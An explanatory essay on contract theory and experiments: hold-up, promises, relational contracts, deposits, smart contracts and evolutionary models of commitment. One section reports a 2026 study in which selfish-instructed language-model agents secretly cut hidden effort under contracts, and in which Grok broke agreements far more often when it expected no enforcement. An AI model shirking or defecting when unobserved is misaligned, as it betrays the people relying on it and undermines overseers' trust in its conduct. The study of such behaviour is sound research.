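One common explanation for incomplete contracts is that nobody can foresee or describe everything that might happen. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this needn't matter. Models of hold-up already assume that people can foresee their possible payoffs and how likely each one is. If so, they can write a contract about those payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

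The difficulty is getting them to report their payoffs truthfully. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, describes a scheme that would work as follows for Ana's motor. Ana and Ben both learn what the finished motor is worth to Ben, but the court doesn't. Ben announces its value and pays Ana 1 less than that. Suppose he is truthful. If Ana adapts the motor, it is worth 6 to him, so he pays her 5, and she keeps 1 after her cost of 4. If she delivers an ordinary motor, she has to pay him and loses 1.

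Ben would like to claim that a motor worth 6 is worthless. Whenever he says a motor is worthless, Ana can challenge him. He must then pay her a fine of 10 and choose whether to buy the motor for 3. If it is worth 6, he buys it, which exposes the lie. If it is worthless, he declines, and Ana must pay an outsider 20 for the false accusation. So Ana challenges only lies, and Ben tells the truth.

Renegotiation undermines this scheme too. Suppose Ben lies about a motor worth 6, Ana challenges him, and he declines to buy it. She now owes the outsider 20, but she and Ben would both be better off splitting that money. If they do, he gets his 10 back, and they can still trade the motor for 3 in the usual way. He ends up with 3, more than the 1 he would have got by telling the truth, and Ana again receives 3 for a motor that cost her 4.

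Maskin solves this by replacing the 20 with a large bet between Ana and Ben, which a computer settles by a random draw the instant a challenge fails. Each is equally likely to pay the other. Ben gains nothing from the bet on average, so it doesn't reward him for making a valid challenge fail. But if Ana dislikes risk, a big enough bet deters her from false accusations as effectively as a fine would.

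Under this result, sometimes called the irrelevance theorem, the parties do as well as they would if they could describe the future, but they may still do badly if effort is hidden. Maskin doesn't suggest that real contracts look like his scheme, and he thinks limits on people's ability to forecast their payoffs may explain why contracts are incomplete.

Hart and Moore's reply, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), offers a model meant to make the theory rigorous. According to Maskin, schemes like his achieve nothing in that model, or in a similar one by Ilya Segal, if there are enough possible circumstances. But both models assume that the parties can renegotiate and don't mind risk. In *Unforeseen Contingencies*, Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2002) describe two people who want to insure each other and can calculate their expected payoffs. The right insurance payments depend on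 the circumstances so intricately that no contract the two can write even approximates them.

Hart eventually changed his mind about his original foundations for the theory. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored*, says Hart had the courage to admit defeat at 60. In 2008 Hart and Moore proposed that a contract also works as a reference point that shapes what each party feels entitled to.

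An experiment with 960 participants gives this idea some support. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) studied an investment that directly benefited the other party, as with Ana's motor. In standard theory, contracts are useless in this situation if people can renegotiate, but option contracts significantly improved incentives to invest compared with having no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the reference-point idea might explain this. A buyer who has agreed to a price of 5 may feel less entitled to demand 3 later, and the seller may be less willing to accept it.

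Contracts may therefore restrain people more than the theory of renegotiation predicts. But hold-up is still a problem. Erlei and Ross report that most experiments on it find too little investment.

### Circumstances a contract can't tell apart

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to AI agents. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested agents to good outcomes. The paper argues that when contracts are incomplete, even the best rules leave a loss, and that agents who care about one another's welfare can remove it.

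Suppose Ana looks after Ben's machine. On half the days the machine is worn, and an overhaul costs her 2 and is worth 5 to him. On the other days it is sound, and an overhaul costs her 1 and is worth nothing. Ana can see which it is, but the contract can only set a payment per overhaul. Ben has to pay at least 2 for her to overhaul a worn machine, and at most 1 for her to leave a sound one alone, so the best he can do is pay for an overhaul every day. This yields an average surplus of 1 per day. If Ana overhauled the machine only when it was worn, the average would be 1.5.

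The paper's theorem assumes that under every contract available to the agents, there is some chance of circumstances in which no outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium. It concludes that self-interested agents always fall short of the best expected total, because they do worse than the best outcome in those circumstances and can at most equal it in all others. Huang and colleagues also show that the shortfall is at least the probability of the least likely circumstance times the smallest loss from a wrong choice. For the overhauls, this bound is 0.5 × 1, which is exactly the gap.

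The result therefore depends almost entirely on this assumption, which doesn't hold for every incomplete contract. If Ben could pay Ana according to the machine's extra earnings, any payment between 2 and 5 would get it overhauled on the right days. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't apply if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, they say, the assumption holds if an agent can defect without changing any of the evidence that the contract relies on, or if the temptation to defect is larger than the biggest penalty available. Both conditions are realistic, but they aren't always met. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, a 2026 simulation of a marketplace, leaves out this qualification when it cites the theorem as proof that no mechanism can close the gap under incomplete contracts.

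Another objection, based on Maskin and Tirole's argument, is that a scheme of announcements and challenges might let the contract distinguish the two kinds of day if Ben also knew whether the machine was worn. Huang and colleagues respond that economists have disputed the assumption that parties can rule out renegotiation.

Their remedy is an agent that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff. Overhauling a worn machine for nothing lowers Ana's own payoff by 2 and raises the total by 3, so she does it if λ is above 2/3. She never overhauls a sound machine, because that lowers both payoffs. This works because Ana knows what the contract can't express. In games with a finite number of actions, a large enough λ can make the best outcome an equilibrium, provided the agents can identify it. In the team that splits its output equally, effort can vary continuously. There, a λ of 1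 raises each member's hours from two to three and the surplus from 24 to 30, but no finite λ gets them to the full four hours.

### Testing the remedy on language models

Huang and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts presented as business decisions. In one version, each player also chose between high and low effort, and this choice was hidden from the contract. Some models were told to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's, and some were told neither. They played without a contract, with an unenforced agreement in plain language, or with an agreement that another model turned into code and a program enforced. The table shows how often the players reached the highest total payoff when effort was hidden, averaged over the five models.

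| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to help the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32% | 82% | 98% |

Enforced contracts led selfish models to cooperate openly in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas and 98% of stag hunts, but the models often put in less effort. When they had no choice over effort, they missed the highest total payoff only 16% of the time, a rate not statistically distinguishable from zero. These results fit the claim that contracts fail to control behavior that can't be observed.

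The stag hunt figures exaggerate the damage because a near miss counts as a complete failure. In the best self-interested equilibrium of that game, one player makes a high effort and the other a low one, and the pair loses only 1/24 as much as it does under mutual defection. Selfish models with enforced contracts earned 87% as much as group-minded models without contracts in the stag hunt, and 63% as much in the prisoner's dilemma.

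The right-hand column is also less informative than it looks, because it mainly shows that models told to maximise the total can do so when they see the payoffs. The middle column is more surprising, because uninstructed models closed most of the gap with an unenforced agreement. From play without contracts or instructions, Huang and colleagues had estimated that four of the five models had a λ close to zero, and concluded that such models would need explicit prosocial instructions to close the gap. The sample prompt in the paper tells the model to honour its commitment, which may account for some of the agreement's effect.

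In a second experiment, five agents shared a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they left doubled each month, up to that limit, so they could catch 50 tons a month for a year, or 600 in total. In another version, the growth rate varied at random. Averaged over all types of contract, replacing five selfish agents with five group-minded ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the fishery going about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons.

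When growth was fixed, enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons. The agents set overly cautious limits and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was inefficient. But a contract could have stated the ideal limit, so the loss came from bad drafting and is little evidence about the theorem.

Huang and colleagues also gave Grok 4.1 Fast fixed contracts and varied only whether they told it the contracts would be enforced. In the two-player games, it broke the agreement 4% of the time when it expected enforcement and 27% when it didn't. In the fishery, the figures were 51% and 85%.

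Agents who care about the total are easy to exploit. If Ana will overhaul a worn machine without pay, a selfish Ben has no reason to pay her, and she loses 2 each time. Huang and colleagues note that a single selfish agent can cause a group to collapse while earning more than the others. People choosing which agents to deploy may therefore face a social dilemma. In the original exchange of motor and pump, an agent with a λ above 2/3 always gives and a selfish one always withholds. Two owners choosing between these agents face the same payoffs as Ana and Ben did, and each does better with a selfish agent.

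Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code for prosocial motives before agreeing to work together. In their experiments, the motive was only a line in the prompt. Such a line is easy to check, but its owner could delete it after the check.

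## What makes an agreement hold: promises, reputation and penalties

Most of the contracts described so far depended on a court or a program to enforce them. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, calls this external enforcement and contrasts it with self-enforcement, in which the parties keep to an agreement because it suits each of them. Almost all real contracts combine the two. Even courts depend on self-enforcement at some level, since judges and officials also need reasons to do what the law requires.

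### Keeping one's word

People often keep promises that no one can enforce. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of students play a game once. The first player could stay out, which gave each of them $5, or go in. If the first player went in, the second could either take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave the first $12 unless it showed a 1. Because a 1 also left the first player with nothing, first players who got nothing never found out whether their partner had rolled.

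In some sessions, the second player could send a handwritten message before the first player chose. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which each player got $7 if the first player stayed out, which made going in less attractive.

| | No messages | Messages from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Second player rolled ($5 version) | 44% | 67% |
| First went in and second rolled ($5 version) | 20% | 50% |
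| Second player rolled ($7 version) | 25% | 49% |
| First went in and second rolled ($7 version) | 8% | 31% |

Of the second players who promised to roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. This gap may overstate the effect of promising, since people who already meant to roll had no reason to withhold a promise. The table is better evidence because it compares whole groups with and without messages. If Ben kept his promises 75% of the time, Ana could expect to gain 1.75 by handing over her motor first.

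Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down. Suppose the second player believes that the first expects a roll with probability τ. Refusing to roll then disappoints the first player by 10τ on average, and the second feels guilt worth 10γτ, where γ measures sensitivity to guilt. Since rolling costs $4, the second player rolls if 10γτ is above 4. Someone with a γ of 0.7 would roll only if τ were above 57%. In the $5 version, allowing messages raised second players' average guess about the first player's expectation from 46% to 64%, enough to make someone with that γ roll.

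Perhaps people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. The correlation between expectations and rolling can't rule this out, because people who intend to roll may assume that others can tell. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the two explanations by switching partners. His 192 subjects chatted in pairs before learning which of them would choose whether to roll. The computer then gave half of the choosers a new partner. Choosers knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner, but the partners didn't know whether a switch had happened.

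In Vanberg's experiment, choosers who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time for the person they had promised. They rolled only 54% of the time for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, and 52% of the time for a new partner who had received no promise. Choosers realised that partners with a promise expected more, but they didn't act on this. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own promises.

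Later experimenters switched partners in the same way in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, where only one player sends a message, and got the opposite result. People who had promised to roll did so 74% of the time for their original partner and 70% for a new partner who had received someone else's promise, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate fell to 59% if the new partner had received no promise. Vanberg's pairs usually promised each other the same thing, which is close to making an agreement. People may feel bound by the agreement itself, while a one-way promise may work mainly by raising expectations. This would reconcile the two results, but nobody predicted it beforehand.

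Other experiments suggest when promises work. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results under a double-blind procedure, so people weren't just trying to impress the experimenters. But in *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a ready-made promise instead of writing their own message, and the players behaved much as they did without messages.

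### Talk and fines in groups

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared talk, fines and a combination of the two in groups sharing a resource such as a fishery. In these experiments, eight players each divide 10 or 25 tokens per round between the resource and a safe alternative. If the group puts a total of *X* tokens into the resource, each of them earns more than it would in the alternative, by an amount proportional to 72 − *X*. The group does best at 36 tokens, or 4.5 per player. From there, one more token earns its owner an extra 30.5 units but reduces the other seven players' combined earnings by 31.5. In the Nash equilibrium, each player puts 8 tokens into the resource, and the group gets only 39% of the possible gain.

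*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the results for groups with 25 tokens per player as a percentage of the possible gain. Players had to pay a fee to fine someone, and the last column shows the results after subtracting both fees and fines.

| What players could do | Gain | Gain after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
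| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Fine only | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, then vote for fines | 93% | 90% |

When players could not talk, they fined each other so often that they would have been better off if fines had not been possible. Some seem to have been retaliating against people they suspected of fining them. Groups that talked and voted for fines broke their agreements 4% of the time, compared with 25% for groups that could talk once but not fine. However, the 4% figure covers only groups that chose to have fines, and these may have been more cooperative to begin with.

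Talking did more than help players find the best joint strategy. Ostrom cites an experiment by Robert Moir in which the experimenter told players this strategy, but that had no effect beyond the next round. Players who could talk repeatedly also scolded whoever had broken the agreement, even though they didn't know who it was.

Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, are more sceptical about fines. In their experiment, letting players punish each other didn't increase cooperation, whether or not they could talk. Informal agreements were significantly more effective.

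### The value of future dealings

When people deal with each other repeatedly, they also have a selfish reason to keep an agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben repeat their exchange every month, and either will stop for good if the other ever withholds a part. Let δ be what a payoff of 1 next month is worth today. It is lower if they are impatient or if their dealings may end. By keeping the pump this month, Ben gains 2 now but loses 3 in every later month. That loss is worth 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3δ/(1 − δ). The agreement therefore enforces itself if

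2 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ 40%.

Even perfectly patient parties need at least a 40% chance each month of another exchange for the agreement to hold. They also must not know which exchange will be the last, or they would reason backward from it and the agreement would fail. Under less favourable conditions, the chance of another exchange must be higher.

| Situation | Lowest δ that works |
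|---|---|
| Exchange stops for good after a breach | 40% |
| Ana notices only after Ben has withheld twice | 63% |
| Exchange resumes after one missed month | 67% |
| Ben can earn 2 a month elsewhere after a breach | 67% |

Reputation can let people trust Ben even if they deal with him only once. If he cheats Ana and other potential partners hear about it, he may lose their business too. But he loses little by cheating her if he can find new partners who haven't heard.

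Ending the exchange for good also hurts Ana, so Ben might expect her to forgive him. It works better if he makes amends by handing over his pump for one month for nothing in return. Ana gets 5 that month, so she has no wish to let him off. Ben gets −2 instead of 3, and a δ of 40% is again enough, both to deter him from cheating and to make him go through with the amends.

A relational contract is an agreement that holds because the parties value their future dealings. Such contracts can cover things that a court can't check, including the adapted motor that Ana wouldn't make for fear of hold-up. Suppose she can adapt one motor each month at a cost of 4, each is worth 6 to Ben, and he promises her a bonus of 4 after delivery. If he refused to pay, he would save 4 now but lose 2 in every later month, so he pays if δ is at least 67%.

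If Ben also paid Ana a fixed monthly fee, he would have less to lose by cheating. But Ana would then have something to lose too, so she would adapt the motor for a smaller bonus, and the threshold would stay at 67%. Jonathan Levin showed more generally in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) that when both parties are neutral toward risk, what they can enforce depends on their total future surplus, not on how they divide it. He also showed that they lose nothing by using the same terms every period. If one party can see only a noisy result of the other's effort, the best contract under standard assumptions pays a single fixed bonus whenever the result is good enough.

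These contracts are vulnerable to mistakes about how much the relationship is worth. Halac (2012) explains that this value limits what each party can credibly promise to pay, and studies what happens when the parties don't both know it. For instance, if Ana overestimates how much Ben gains from future motors, she may rely on a bonus he won't pay.

### Deposits and paid exits

A deposit can make up for a short or uncertain future. If Ana and Ben each leave 1 with a third party and lose it if they withhold a part, cheating gains them only 1, and the threshold for δ falls from 40% to 25%. A deposit above 2 is enough even for a single exchange, as a fine of that size would be, but nobody has to pursue the cheater to collect it. If the third party detects only a quarter of breaches, the deposit has to be more than 8.

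As with Ana's fine for taking the smaller reward, the largest penalty isn't always best, because breaking the agreement may turn out better overall. Suppose Ana has agreed to buy Ben's only pump for 3.5. It is worth 5 to her, and giving it up costs him 2, so each gains 1.5. Before delivery, there is a 20% chance that another buyer offers him 4 and a 20% chance that one offers 9.

| Rule | Ana's average gain | Ben's average gain | Total for the two |
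|---|---|---|---|
| Ben can't leave | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Ben can leave for free | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Ben can leave by paying Ana 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

If Ben can leave the agreement without paying, he sells to the buyer who offers 4, even though Ana values the pump more. If he must pay between 0.5 and 5.5 to leave, he leaves only for the offer of 9. Courts usually award enough to cover the victim's lost gain, which here is 1.5, within this range.

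Letting people leave an agreement for a price has less advantage over banning exit if renegotiation is quick and cheap, because Ben could then buy his release from Ana even under a ban. A ban may be safer if nobody can estimate the victim's loss, or if the person who leaves couldn't afford to pay for it.

Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed "leveled commitment contracts" for software agents, in which either side can withdraw without giving a reason by paying a penalty fixed in advance. But each side would rather the other withdrew first. Suppose the penalty is 3, Ben has an outside offer worth 4 more to him than the contract, and he has to decide before Ana does. He gains 1 by leaving. If he waits, he gains 7 if Ana leaves (the extra 4 plus her penalty) and nothing if she stays, because he has missed his offer. He should therefore wait whenever he sees more than a 1 in 7 chance that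 she will leave.

Sandholm and Lesser showed that, even when agents hold back like this, leveled commitment can benefit both sides and enable deals that no fully binding contract could. With well-chosen penalties, it also can't do worse than a binding contract, because a high enough penalty has the same effect as a ban on backing out.

### What an outside enforcer has to observe

A court has to treat outcomes alike if it can't tell them apart. In Watson's example, a worker chooses one of three projects or does nothing. The manager sees the choice, but the court sees only a good or bad signal.

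| Project | Worker's cost | Manager's revenue | Chance of a good signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 11 | 19 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 25% |
| 3 | 22 | 28 | 100% |

Project 1 yields the largest surplus, 8, while the other two yield 6 each. But no bonus for a good signal will make the worker choose project 1. The worker prefers project 2 to it if the bonus is below 40, and prefers project 3 to it if the bonus is above 22. With a court alone, the pair can therefore get at most 6.

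They may get 8 if they work together every month and the manager also promises an informal reward for project 1. If the court enforces a bonus of 28, the worker gains only 3 by switching to another project. If they go back to the best court-enforced contract after a breach of the informal promise, they lose a combined 2 a month, so the promise holds if δ is at least 60%. Without the bonus, the worker would gain 11 by doing nothing, and δ would have to be at least 85%.

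Without a court, however, a breach would cost them the full 8 a month, and a δ of 58% would be enough. The court reduces the temptation to cheat, but it also makes a breakdown less costly. Whether formal contracts help informal ones therefore depends on the case. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* argues that the two can complement each other, and points out that many organisations have strict attendance rules that managers routinely let employees bend. Such a rule gives both sides an unattractive arrangement to fall back on if cooperation breaks down.

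### When enforcement weakens goodwill

Penalties and controls can also change how people feel about an agreement. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player 120 points, and a second player received 2 points for each point the first gave up. The second player could require a minimum gift. On average, first players gave 23 points when no minimum was set and 17.5 when they had to give at least 10. Many first players seem to have taken the requirement as a sign of distrust.

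Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated Falk and Kosfeld's experiment four times with 476 subjects. They also found that control made some people less generous, but this effect was usually too small to make control counterproductive. The effect therefore seems real, but it is probably usually smaller than Falk and Kosfeld found.

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) found that binding contracts helped people cooperate, but that trust fell when the contracts were no longer available. People had apparently attributed their partners' cooperation to the contract, whereas those with non-binding agreements gave their partners more of the credit. However, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger (2002) surveyed firms that outsource information services and found that more detailed contracts tended to accompany closer informal cooperation.

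Putting a price on a breach can make it seem more acceptable. When Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late from Israeli day-care centres, lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. *Compensation and Incentives to Breach* reports a related experiment in which players could abandon a partner for a better deal. When the partner would receive compensation, players were willing to leave for less money, and the partners punished them less. Making a breach more acceptable is useful if breaking the agreement is better overall, as with Ben's offer of 9, but harmful if the price is lower than the damage.

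### Agreements that execute themselves

A program can hold deposits and pay them out without a court. Nick Szabo, who called such programs "smart contracts" in the 1990s, compared them to vending machines. Many now run on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single party controls. If Ana and Ben wanted to swap two digital assets, a program could collect both and release them together. Neither would have to go first, and neither could take the other's asset while keeping their own.

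When the goods are a motor and a pump, the program can't detect whether a part has arrived or works. Someone has to report this, and that person may lie or make a mistake. Some schemes instead hold a deposit from each party until both confirm that they are satisfied. But if Ben keeps the pump, Ana still does better by confirming and getting her own deposit back. Her threat to leave the money locked up is credible only if she is angry enough to give up her own deposit.

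Automatic execution can leave the parties no time to renegotiate, as with the instant bet in Maskin's scheme. But it also leaves a judge no time to excuse an honest mistake or an emergency, and Ben can't pay to leave unless someone programmed that option.

People can still override a program if enough of those who run it agree. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, to take about 3.6 million ether, worth tens of millions of dollars. Most of Ethereum's users then switched to an altered ledger that returned the money, while a minority kept using the original, now called Ethereum Classic.

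## Whether the practice of making agreements spreads in a population

Courts, deposits and programs can hold people to an agreement, but someone has to propose it first, and arranging it takes effort. Researchers can use evolutionary game theory to study whether a habit of proposing agreements would spread among people who tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than work out their best strategy.

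### Copying whoever earns more

In these models, each member of a population follows a fixed strategy, such as always withholding. Members meet at random and play a game once. From time to time, a member, say Ana, compares her average payoff with another member's, say Ben's, and may switch to his strategy. The probability that she switches is 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more he earns and β is how strongly earnings influence her. If Ben earns 3 more, she copies him 57% of the time when β is 0.1 and 95% of the time when β is 1. Very occasionally, a member tries a strategy at random.

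The models usually assume that these random trials are so rare that a new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Nearly everyone therefore follows the same strategy at any given time, and the results describe how often each strategy prevails. In a large population, strategy A replaces B more easily than B replaces A if A earns more than B when half the population follows each.

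### Proposers and the people they meet

The computer scientist The Anh Han has developed many of these models with various colleagues. Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, began with four strategies, and Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, added a fifth, the free-rider:

- A proposer asks the other player to agree to cooperate and pays a cost ε to arrange the agreement. She gives if the other accepts and refuses to play otherwise.
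- A plain cooperator always gives and accepts any agreement, but never proposes one.
- A defector always withholds and refuses agreements.
- A fake committer accepts an agreement and then withholds, which means paying the proposer compensation δ.
- A free-rider gives if someone else proposes an agreement and withholds otherwise.

The table applies the 2013 model to the exchange of motor and pump, where giving costs 2 and is worth 5 to the other player. Arranging an agreement costs 1 and the compensation is 4. When two proposers meet, each is equally likely to pay the arrangement cost.

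| Payoff to | Meeting a proposer | Meeting a plain cooperator | Meeting a defector | Meeting a fake committer | Meeting a free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain cooperator | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Defector | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free-rider | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a population split equally between proposers and free-riders, proposers average 2.25 and free-riders 1.5, so proposers have the advantage. They also have it against defectors and fake committers. More generally, if giving costs *c* and is worth *b*, proposers have the advantage over all three when

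ε < 2(*b* − *c*)/3 and δ > *c* + 3ε/4.

The first condition keeps free-riders from doing better than proposers, and the second keeps fake committers from doing so. In the exchange, arranging an agreement must cost less than 2. If it costs 1, the compensation must be more than 2.75. Han and colleagues found that raising the compensation makes little difference once it is high enough, so the arrangement cost matters most.

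The 2012 paper includes a numerical example without free-riders, in which giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. Arranging an agreement lowers the proposer's payoff by 0.05, even if the other player refuses it, and the compensation is 4. With 100 members and a β of 1, the population consisted of proposers 77% of the time, defectors 19%, and plain cooperators and fake committers 2% each. In simulations, proposers remained the most common type even when members tried random strategies up to 10% of the time.

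Defectors keep coming back because plain cooperators, who give up nothing to arrange agreements, do slightly better than proposers and can gradually replace them. Defectors then exploit the plain cooperators and take over, until proposers spread again.

These models put the compensation directly into the payoffs, so a fake committer always pays it and nobody pays to run a court. Han and colleagues suggest that the compensation could represent a deposit, a legal penalty, a loss of reputation or guilt. As with a deposit, if the proposer collects the compensation only half the time, it has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

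*Words are not Wind* (2023) replaces enforced compensation with reputation. Cooperation evolved in almost every case where the benefit of cooperating exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and arranging an agreement. But when people often misperceived others' actions, defecting strategies spread and reduced cooperation where the benefit was much larger than these costs.

### Free-riding on agreements

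Proposers solve one social dilemma and create another, because everyone benefits from agreements but would rather someone else arranged them. A free-rider who meets a proposer gets a payoff of 3, while the proposer gets 2.

Free-riding is partly self-limiting, because two free-riders who meet get nothing. In a large population of proposers and free-riders, the two types earn the same, 2.4 on average, when 80% are proposers. When more than 20% are free-riders, proposers earn more. A higher arrangement cost lowers the share of proposers at which the two types earn the same. That share is half when the cost is 2, and it falls to zero as the cost approaches 3.

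One remedy is for proposers to refuse to deal with anyone who won't pay half the cost of arranging the agreement. Han and colleagues show that such proposers have the advantage if ε < 2(*b* − *c*) and δ > *c* + ε/4. In the exchange, this raises the limit on the arrangement cost from 2 to 6, the whole surplus from mutual giving. But if arranging an agreement costs almost nothing, proposers do slightly better not to ask for a share, because the request deters some people who would have cooperated.

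Another remedy is to let a third party arrange the agreement for everyone. Han, Pereira and colleagues found in *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions* that this can lead to much higher cooperation in groups. But they assume the third party is generous or has no costs, so some of the improvement comes from leaving out the cost of arranging the agreement.

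### Agreements compared with punishment

People could also skip the agreement and punish defectors afterward, giving up some of their own payoff to do so. Han and colleagues compared the two methods in the 2013 paper's prisoner's dilemma, where giving again takes 1 from the giver and adds 2 for the recipient. Arranging an agreement or punishing a defector took about 0.05 from the player who did it. A punishment had to take about 14 from the defector, seven times what the recipient gains from giving, to produce as much cooperation as agreements did.

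Agreements have some advantages over punishment. A proposer receives compensation if the other player cheats, while a punisher loses to the defector and then gives up more to punish them. Proposers can also refuse to play with open defectors. In some experiments and models, people punish cooperators as well as defectors, but under an agreement only players who accepted it and then broke it owe compensation.

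Punishment does better than agreements whose cost is not shared when both that cost and the penalty are large. Free-riders do well when agreements are expensive, but punishers can fine them for not cooperating when nobody has proposed an agreement.

### How many must join

In groups, a proposer also has to decide how many others must join before she contributes. Treaties set similar thresholds. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances needed 11 ratifications to enter into force, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed at least 55.

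*Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2017) models proposers who go ahead with a project only if a minimum number of members, including themselves, commit to it. When arranging an agreement is costly, proposers have the advantage over defectors only if this minimum is above *N* + 1 − *r*, where *N* is the size of the group and *r* is the total benefit from a contribution divided by its cost.

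In the earlier example of five neighbours, a contribution costs 2.5 and is worth 1 to each of the five, so *r* is 2. The minimum then has to be above 4, which means that all five must join. If each contribution were worth 2 to each neighbour, *r* would be 4 and a minimum of three would be enough. A proposer should never be willing to contribute alone, because *r* is always below *N* in a social dilemma.

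Rational neighbours settled on three participants. Imitators, however, see that participants get 0.5 each while those who stay home get 3, so they stay home too, even though the project then collapses. A minimum of five participants prevents this, but it also lets a single refusal stop the project, as in Reischmann and Oechssler's mechanism. If 20% of the population are defectors, a proposer's four partners will all be willing to join only 41% of the time.

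The arrangement cost matters in groups too. For the five neighbours, proposers have the advantage over free-riders only if the cost is below about 1.1. Han and colleagues found in simulations that the most successful minimum rises as the arrangement cost increases and as contributions become less productive.

They also studied agreements that last for several rounds. If some members prove to be fake committers, a proposer can either demand compensation and end the agreement or carry on as long as enough people contribute. In groups of five with an *r* of 3, proposers did well by starting only if at least four members committed. They could then tolerate some cheating if the agreement lasted fewer than about 10 rounds, but had to insist on four actual contributors if it lasted more than about 40. Tolerating cheats does more harm in a long agreement because they can exploit it for longer.

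### Rewarding people for joining or for complying

An institution with a limited budget can reward people for joining an agreement, reward them for keeping it, or punish them for breaking it. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, compared these options in a model where an agreement forms only if both players join, and they then share its cost.

Suppose the institution can spend 3 per person in the exchange. If it punishes people who break the agreement, those who join and comply each get 3 minus half the cost of the agreement. Punishment doesn't affect people who never join, so the agreement must cost less than 6 for those who comply to do better than people who refuse to join and then defect. If the institution instead pays the 3 to those who comply, the limit rises to 12, because the reward gives people a reason to join.

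In Han's simulations, rewarding compliance produced more cooperation than punishing breaches, except when both the budget and the cost of joining were low. Spending part of the budget on rewards for joining usually increased cooperation further, especially alongside punishment, and the best share to spend this way was larger when joining cost more. But if the share was too large, fake committers took over, because they could collect the reward for joining and too little money was left to make them comply.

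Occasional mistakes about joining also helped. If everyone joins correctly, people who cooperate only under an agreement earn the same as those who always cooperate, so those who always cooperate can spread by chance and leave the population open to exploitation. When a mistake prevents an agreement, these people may lose out, which keeps their numbers down.

The comparison assumes that a reward costs the institution as much as an equally large punishment. But once most people comply, the institution has to keep paying rewards and rarely has to punish anyone. Han acknowledges that rewards might then cost more.

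### More cooperation can mean less welfare

Suppose the agreement in the exchange costs 8, split equally between two people, and the institution rewards each of them with 3 for complying. Each person pays 4, gains 3 from the exchange and receives the reward, ending up with 2. Refusing would leave them with 0, so the practice can spread. But someone has to fund the rewards. If we subtract that funding, each person is 1 worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

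Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, found losses of this kind in simulations where most players cooperated. In their model, players can also leave after making an agreement. Both then receive a fixed payoff that is higher than for mutual defection but lower than for mutual cooperation. Without rewards or penalties, the option to leave made players slightly more willing to accept agreements, but they then mostly left instead of cooperating.

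Song and Han compared a strict rule, which rewards only those who agree and cooperate, with a flexible one that also rewards those who agree and then leave. The strict rule produced more cooperation because the flexible one let people collect the reward without cooperating. But the flexible rule led to higher total welfare when the payoff for leaving was high and the budget was small. With small rewards, many people won't cooperate anyway, and it is better for them to leave than to defect on each other. When agreements cost more, the strict rule was better for welfare in a wider range of cases.

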